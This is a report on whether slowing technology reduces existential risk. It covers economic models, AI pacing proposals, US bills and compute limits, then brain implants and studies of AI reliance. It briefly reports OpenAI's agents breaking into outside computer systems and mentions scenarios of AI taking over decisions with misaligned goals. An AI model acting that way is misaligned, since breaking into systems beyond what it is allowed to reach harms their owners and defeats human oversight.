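The argument also depends on everything that affects safety speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where the first factor represents technology and the second represents safety. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the total hazard over all time from finite to infinite, which removes any chance of long-term survival. AI could fit this case if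 it speeds up research much more than it speeds up lawmaking or agreements between countries.

### When speed itself adds danger

Faster progress doesn't change the total transition risk if each new technology has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it is introduced. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's colour represents how dangerous the invention is. Drawing faster doesn't change the colours, so only stopping before a dangerous draw would help.

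Faster progress can also make a transition more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for testing. Suppose the 50-year period in the earlier example ends with a transition that carries a 10% risk. The chance of survival is then 55% at normal speed and 70% at double speed. But if moving faster raises the transition risk above about 30%, the slower path is safer. With a background hazard of only 0.1% a year, that threshold falls to about 12%.

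The next table compares three assumptions. In each case, the transition takes 50 years at normal speed, and the transition risk over that time totals 10%. In the last two columns, the transition hazard rises in proportion to speed.

| Speed of progress | Survival: 1% yearly hazard, fixed transition risk | Survival: 1% yearly hazard, transition hazard rises with speed | Survival: 0.1% yearly hazard, transition hazard rises with speed |
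|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 35% | 86% |
| Normal | 55% | 55% | 86% |
| Double | 70% | 63% | 79% |
| Five times | 81% | 53% | 58% |

When the transition hazard rises with speed, total risk is lowest at √(s/r) times normal speed, where s and r are the total state and transition hazards at normal speed. That is about 2.2 times normal speed in the third column and 0.7 times in the last.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025 revision, updated January 2026) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

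The quoted passage doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing down is safer only in very narrow circumstances. If the safest speed is above zero, permanent stagnation isn't the safest choice, but the world could already be moving faster than that speed. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how much state risk progress could remove and how much danger haste adds. Natural disasters account for almost none of that state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is below one in 870,000, so the case for speed depends on human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons.

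### Will richer societies buy safety?

In their second argument, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Richer people gain less from a little extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as a society grows richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it for pollution.

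In the model, a society could consume everything its technology A allows, but it chooses to consume only a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. If β is larger than α, a society can become both richer and safer.

If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology while x stays the same doubles the hazard. If the society also cuts x by 40%, the hazard falls by 28% while consumption still rises by 20%. Repeating this with every doubling shrinks the hazard towards zero fast enough to keep the total risk finite. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The prospect of a better future also gives people a reason to spend more on safety today. Goff notes in *Scale and Existential Risk* that sacrifices for safety have to be more effective when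 the model also includes transition risk.

Others doubt that wealth would have this effect. According to an online digest titled *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model linked risk to consumption, while technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The newer model links risk directly to technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers this criticism. In an early draft written alone, Aschenbrenner also conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

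Timing is another difficulty. Many graphs in the early paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cover hundreds of years, and a commenter in a forum discussion asked why, when debates about AI usually concern the next 20 to 100. At 2% annual growth, incomes take 35 years to double. If the main dangers from AI arrive within a few years, rising incomes will have little time to change policy, unless AI also makes people richer very quickly.

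The model also assumes that a single planner chooses x, while in practice safety depends on competing companies and governments. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger from advanced AI depends partly on market structure and on institutions that affect the balance between speed and safety. A company that spends more on safety may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer a safer industry.

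*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the standard models, in which societies increasingly put safety before growth, a pattern consistent with the data. But much of the safety that people buy, such as cleaner air or safer workplaces, benefits the country that pays for it. Preventing extinction benefits everyone, including future generations who cannot help pay for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

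The Australian Treasury lecture reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much spending to reduce the existential risk from AI could be justified. In some versions, the figure is 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's main version on that assumption, it is above 8%. If spending to reduce shared dangers rose faster than income as countries grew richer, that would support Trammell and Aschenbrenner. If it stayed low while the dangers grew, their second argument would fail, though the first would still hold wherever technology itself made the world safer.

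### How much risk could growth justify?

Even if faster growth raises the risk of extinction, some people might accept that risk in return for much greater wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would tolerate. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, which they think could raise economic growth towards 20–30% a year. In their main scenarios, AI takes over the most important decisions, and the outcome depends on whether its goals are compatible with human welfare.

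A simplified calculation shows what decides the answer. Let U₀ be the value of life at today's income and U₁ its value after the growth. If extinction has a value of zero, a gamble with extinction risk q is worth taking only if (1 − q) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so

q < 1 − U₀/U₁.

Suppose people today consume ten times the amount at which life is barely worth living, and AI would make them 1,000 times richer. If the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, AI would make life four times as valuable, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 75%. But suppose the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer, so that life is worth 1 − 1/m when consumption is m times the amount at which life is barely worth living. Life today is then worth 0.9, and no amount of wealth can raise its value above 1. The planner would accept a risk of at most 10%, however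 fast the economy grew.

Growiec and Prettner find that, with realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. The opposite result holds only if the value of each moment of life rises without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

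Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. In their model this makes growth safer, because rich people spend more on safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that it makes a gamble on growth less attractive, because rich people gain little from more wealth. Both conclusions can be true, since a society might benefit from growing richer by safe means and have good reason to refuse a particularly dangerous technology. Surveys of happiness and studies of what people pay to avoid danger provide some evidence on how quickly this happens, but nobody has observed people 1,000 times richer than people are today. AI might also improve health or lengthen lives, which would raise the acceptable risk even if extra consumption were worth very little.

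### Using the extra time

Delay makes a technological transition safer only if people use the time well. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying AI much more capable than people by a year lowers the total risk if it reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases other dangers. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would lower the AI risk by about one percentage point.

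The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, with AI responsible for about ten percentage points. The remaining seven points, from other dangers, come to about 0.07 points a year. On these figures, delay would be worthwhile even if safety research achieved only a tenth of what McAleese expected. However, both figures are personal judgements, and delay would be less useful if some of the other dangers came from transitions that would happen anyway.

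A model from November 2026 examines what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines an AI company that divides its compute between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the company's best model. The term h(F) is the state hazard of having that model in the world, and k(F) × dF/dt is the transition hazard of building a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

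The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, at full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a normal month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure reproduces the project's judgement that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%.

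Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the hazard below about 5% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would need to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they would need about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can meet both limits.

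One schedule succeeds if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For the first year, the company uses all its compute for safety. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Even at 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

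Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the compute for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models spend longer in use before development is complete. Under the same assumption, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly safe and the company returns with more compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. But this benefit depends on transition hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk instead.

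The best time to pause depends on how much safety knowledge carries over to later models. If all of it does, it is best to pause at the start. If half is lost but stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time is just over nine months into the 18-month period. Pausing then gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

The model counts only danger from AI, so it omits the nuclear and biological risks that continue during a delay. It also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends when development is complete. The 75% starting risk is far above the 5–10% medians in surveys of AI researchers. Gan presents the results as consequences of the scenario's judgements, not as estimates. Lowering the starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged, because Gan lowers the permitted hazard in the same proportion.

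Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. AI companies could get indirect evidence by testing how many dangerous failures in newer models are still prevented by safety methods developed for older ones. If the methods kept working, an early pause would look more valuable. If they quickly stopped working, researchers would need to use a delay to develop new methods for each generation of models, and the case for slowing down would be weaker.

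## Should the pace of development be slowed, steered or left alone?

Governments and companies have to choose a policy without knowing how much a delay would improve safety. They can give up certain research, change the order in which technologies arrive, press ahead, or prepare society to withstand harm. Many proposals combine these approaches.

### Giving up some research

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made the best-known case for giving up research, which Joy called relinquishment. He worried most about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules). An atomic bomb needs rare materials and explodes only once, but a small group might make an engineered virus or a microscopic robot with little more than knowledge, and the virus or robot might then copy itself. Joy reasoned that if knowledge is the only scarce ingredient,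 people have to limit their pursuit of that knowledge.

Joy did not expect defences to arrive in time. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed protective nanomachines that would act as an immune system for all life on Earth. Joy pointed out that the machines could malfunction and attack living things, as immune systems attack the body in autoimmune disease.

His main precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons would take enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer not developing them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and the treaty still has no inspection system.

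Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed about the dangers but thought Joy wanted to give up far too much. He argued that no government could simply cancel nanotechnology, because it grows out of a trend towards smaller devices in many industries. Abandoning it would mean losing possible treatments for cancer and other diseases. If responsible researchers stopped, the work might continue underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added that only a totalitarian system could enforce a broad ban. Joy had already conceded that inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale, because dangerous and commercial research look alike.

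Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree, for example, never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance, so people would lose some privacy under his approach too.

A recent case in biology supports the narrower approach. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Giving them up meant losing little, because nobody was close to making them and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without living cells. AI is a much harder case because companies already earn large sums from it.

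### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 16, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk over those six years is 26%. If all technology moves twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk falls to 14%. If only the defence moves twice as fast, it arrives two years before the danger and the risk disappears.

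Cryptographers have tried to develop defences against quantum attacks before those attacks are possible. The US agency NIST began a competition for quantum-resistant encryption methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, when no one had yet built a quantum computer that could break the old methods. Organisations can therefore start replacing their systems now.

It is often hard to tell in advance which work is protective. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI safer. The method also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew much more money into AI.

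McAleese recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Advanced AI could be either kind. AI that reliably shared human goals could help prevent engineered pandemics, which is a reason to build it before biotechnology becomes more dangerous, but AI with the wrong goals could be worse than the pandemics. McAleese also notes that harmful versions of a technology may be easier to build than safe ones. For example, engineers made hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still have no practical fusion power station.

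Some technologies are easier to classify as defensive. Better air filters in public buildings, for example, would reduce infections from both natural and engineered viruses and give an attacker almost no help.

### The case for speed

Delay also means more deaths. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

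Heart disease, strokes and cancer kill about 30 million people a year. If AI could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year might lead to 30 million deaths. That is about 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. McAleese's guess of one point a year exceeds this threshold, but the conclusion would reverse if the reduction were a tenth as large. The number of deaths caused by delay is probably lower than 30 million, since AI is unlikely to prevent every such death and other medical research would continue.

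Economic growth can also reduce poverty. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and China's growth since 1980 has lifted a similar number out of extreme poverty. Faster technological development would help the poorest only if it reached them, but a general slowdown would probably hurt them more than it would hurt the rich.

Supporters of speed also argue that a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone for years, but a weaker one against an agreement that both sides can check or a delay shorter than the leading country's lead.

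### Preparing for shocks

Resilience means preparing institutions to absorb harm and recover from it. It helps with unforeseen dangers because managers can keep spare hospital beds or offline backups without knowing which emergency is coming. In June 2026, a leading AI developer proposed a national resilience strategy for compute, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and also recommends speeding up defensive uses of AI.

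No institution can recover from human extinction, and preparing for smaller disasters takes time. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems in July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Building resilience can therefore be a reason to slow development as well as an alternative to slowing it.

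### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, so the tools for slowing down together must exist before anyone needs them.

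The number of signatories soon rose to 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording played down the danger. Vague wording probably attracted more signatures, but it left the main question open. As late as November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

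### A wait of 60 to 90 days

At the end of that month, Amodei (2026) gave a more specific answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

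The most novel proposal is a waiting period. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every four months, a two-month wait leaves them with a system about 71% as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every month, the figure would be 25%. The rule therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

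Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the same forecasting model as Lifland, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but all of these estimated delays are much shorter.

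The main disagreement is therefore over how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

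### Who benefits from regulation?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. For example, large AI companies could afford audits that might ruin a small competitor.

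Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the charge some support. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than an existing proposal and thought the bill might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Amodei's November plan fits the charge less well. A waiting period would burden the leading companies most, because it applies to the most capable new models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. One safeguard against capture is for governments to write the standards themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports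 and other groups asked the Senate for this in September.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

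The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Others want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for one, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. A critic in the magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise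 AI that already exists. To prevent superintelligence, a ban has to cover what leads to it, because once a system clearly qualifies, someone has already built it. But a broader ban prohibits more useful work, which was Kurzweil's objection to Joy.

### Why compute limits weaken

Governments can measure training compute more easily than danger, so many proposals limit how much compute a developer may use. Algorithmic progress weakens any such limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how quickly the requirement would fall for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

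| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A regulator would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep prohibiting that model. As the limit fell, it would cover more harmless projects and smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, 100 chips of the same kind would be enough after about six years at the slowest rate and less than two years at the fastest. The number of chips needed may fall more slowly in practice, because some algorithms save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones.

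Fixed compute thresholds may already be too high. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but some state-of-the-art Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer.

Developers could also get around a limit by splitting a training run among many small sites, or by giving a finished model more computing power for each answer. Finished models are especially hard to control. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained.

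### What a verifiable slowdown requires

Barnett describes a system in which governments would ban training runs above a set size and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track new chips from the factory and use monitoring devices to check what the chips were doing. Because better algorithms would undermine the limit, they would also have to restrict some AI research. Each country would need to let others verify its compliance with these measures.

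The chips are the easiest part to track. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Smuggled chips and military sites are harder to check. If governments did not trust the monitoring devices, they could disconnect the chips and invite a rival's inspectors to confirm this, but would then lose the benefits of existing AI.

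Research is harder to monitor than chips. Inspectors could interview leading researchers regularly, since relatively few people can advance the most capable models. But interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A waiting period is simpler to enforce within one country, because evaluators inside a company could check which models its researchers use. The evaluators would still have to decide whether a new model improves enough on the last for the rule to apply, and a rival government would have no reason to trust their reports unless its own inspectors could check them. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, while most are still easy to find, even if they never decide to slow development.

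## How far have people and machines already been joined?

People can join with machines by having devices implanted in their bodies, by handing part of their thinking to software, and by treating software as a companion or letting it act for them. Most implants that connect to the nervous system treat illness or disability, while hundreds of millions of healthy people already use AI for writing, answers and advice. Whether such tools become part of a person's mind is a separate, philosophical question.

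### Implants in ordinary use

Cochlear implants give many deaf people a sense of hearing. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands. Up to about two dozen electrodes in the inner ear then stimulate the auditory nerve, each at the place corresponding to one band. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 cells that stimulate this nerve, so the implant's sound is coarse by comparison, and users often need months of practice to follow speech. Surgeons had implanted about a million of these devices by 2022.

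Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through thin wires into the brain, most often to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. More than 160,000 people had received it by 2019. Older systems keep sending pulses at whatever setting the doctor chose. In February 2025, US regulators approved a version that measures brain activity and adjusts the pulses on its own.

### From brain signals to text

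Producing text with a brain–computer interface is harder, because the interface must decode what a person is trying to say. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive use so far. The participant is a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech.

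The system detects the brain activity that occurs when he tries to speak, even if he makes no sound. It does not read his thoughts in general. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer takes two measurements of nearby neural activity from each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest measurements to estimate the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak, and the system can read the finished sentence aloud in a synthetic copy of his former voice. Two other decoders let him move a cursor and click by imagining hand movements.

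He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed about 6 or 7 words a minute, using a head-controlled mouse or an interpreter who understood his speech.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. The system was less accurate in everyday conversation, where it got 53.3% of his sentences completely right at first. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, the 53.3% figure would imply a word accuracy of about 94%. At 99.2%, more than 90% of such sentences would be completely right.

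Part of the gap comes from how he chose to speak. When he tried to speak aloud in tests, accuracy exceeded 99% at about 31 words a minute. Silent speech tired him less and was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

### How fast is the link?

The table roughly converts speeds in words into bits, the standard unit of information. It counts five characters per word, as typists do, and only about one bit per character, because English is so predictable. It ignores errors.

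| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Implant, attempted speech, laboratory record in 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Implant, attempted speech, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The figures for conversation, smartphones and the 2023 record come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The record-setting system used a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and got about one word in four wrong. Since then, accuracy has improved much more than speed.

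Practice can also make an interface faster. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who types by trying to move his fingers. His speed rose from 30–40 to 110 characters a minute, although the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed.

Results in other languages are harder to compare. A woman with ALS in Shanghai produced about 80 Mandarin characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud, with more than 95% accuracy, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). Each character represents a whole syllable, so 80 characters a minute is much faster speech than 80 English letters a minute. One of her two implants picks up the signals behind Mandarin's tones, which distinguish words that otherwise sound alike. The team has not yet published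 the result in a paper.

A device outside the body can sometimes work better than an implant. Card and colleagues had their participant select squares on a screen with the implant and then with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. On a grid of small squares, the participant achieved 2.9 bits a second with the implant and 0.8 with the eye tracker. With larger squares, the rates were 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker.

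People may not be able to use a much faster link from brain to machine. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. Healthy people can already speak at roughly that rate, so if the estimate is right, more electrodes would help paralysed people catch up but do little to speed up anyone else.

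Devices can also send information into the nervous system, though the results so far are modest. In a 2025 trial of a retinal implant with 378 pixels, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could see meaningfully better, in most cases well enough to read letters. Other researchers have produced sensations of touch by stimulating the brain directly, and in one person the stimulation still worked after ten years.

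### Recipients and failures

Far fewer people have brain–computer interfaces than cochlear implants. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that counted 67 recipients in long-term trials from 1998 to 2023 and another that counted 214 under a broader definition.

The number of people with brain implants is now growing faster. Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk, says it has worked with more than 30 participants (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In China, about 120 people have lived with an implant for more than a month (Yicai Global, *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*, December 2026).

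China's regulator registered a brain implant called NEO in March 2026, and a hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial implantation on 13 July. 王 (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, describes the operation as the world's first commercial implantation of an approved device of this kind. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and do not enter the brain. They pick up signals that control an external device, which helps the patient use a paralysed hand.

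In the United States, these implants are still experimental. In November, regulators allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active trial for people who cannot speak and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. Paradromics, a competitor, announced in September that its first participant had used a fully implanted device to talk with her grandchildren by phone. Card's participant still has wires through his skin, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him to a cart of computers.

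The safety record is encouraging but short. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related problems among the 14 people who received implants in the BrainGate trial between 2004 and 2021, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, and about half were skin irritation and similar changes around the connector. No one had a device-related infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment.

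Electrodes can deteriorate over several years. Researchers found damage to the metal and insulation of electrodes removed from three people after about three to six years. In 2024, most of the flexible threads in Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of his brain tissue within weeks of surgery. Engineers changed the software to get more from the remaining electrodes, and he regained good control of a computer cursor. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Arbaugh and reports Musk's belief that people and machines will become one.

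A woman in the Netherlands used another implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it then became unreliable, though her doctors found no technical fault, and she stopped using it 7.5 years after the operation. A device that people depend on this much can harm them if it stops working.

### Handing over memory, writing and judgement

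People have long used notebooks and calculators to save mental effort, but language models can also take over writing and judgement. Researchers study how this affects people's own abilities by testing them after taking the AI away.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints than without AI. In a later exam, which all the students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

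Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored better than those who only had it write code, but they may have been more interested in learning.

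Two studies measured recall after people used ChatGPT. André Barcaui randomly assigned 120 university students to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is a weak test of memory in general, because people would also struggle to quote an essay that a friend had written for them.

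The evidence on judgement comes mostly from medicine. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given only correct advice. A 2025 study in Poland looked at 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

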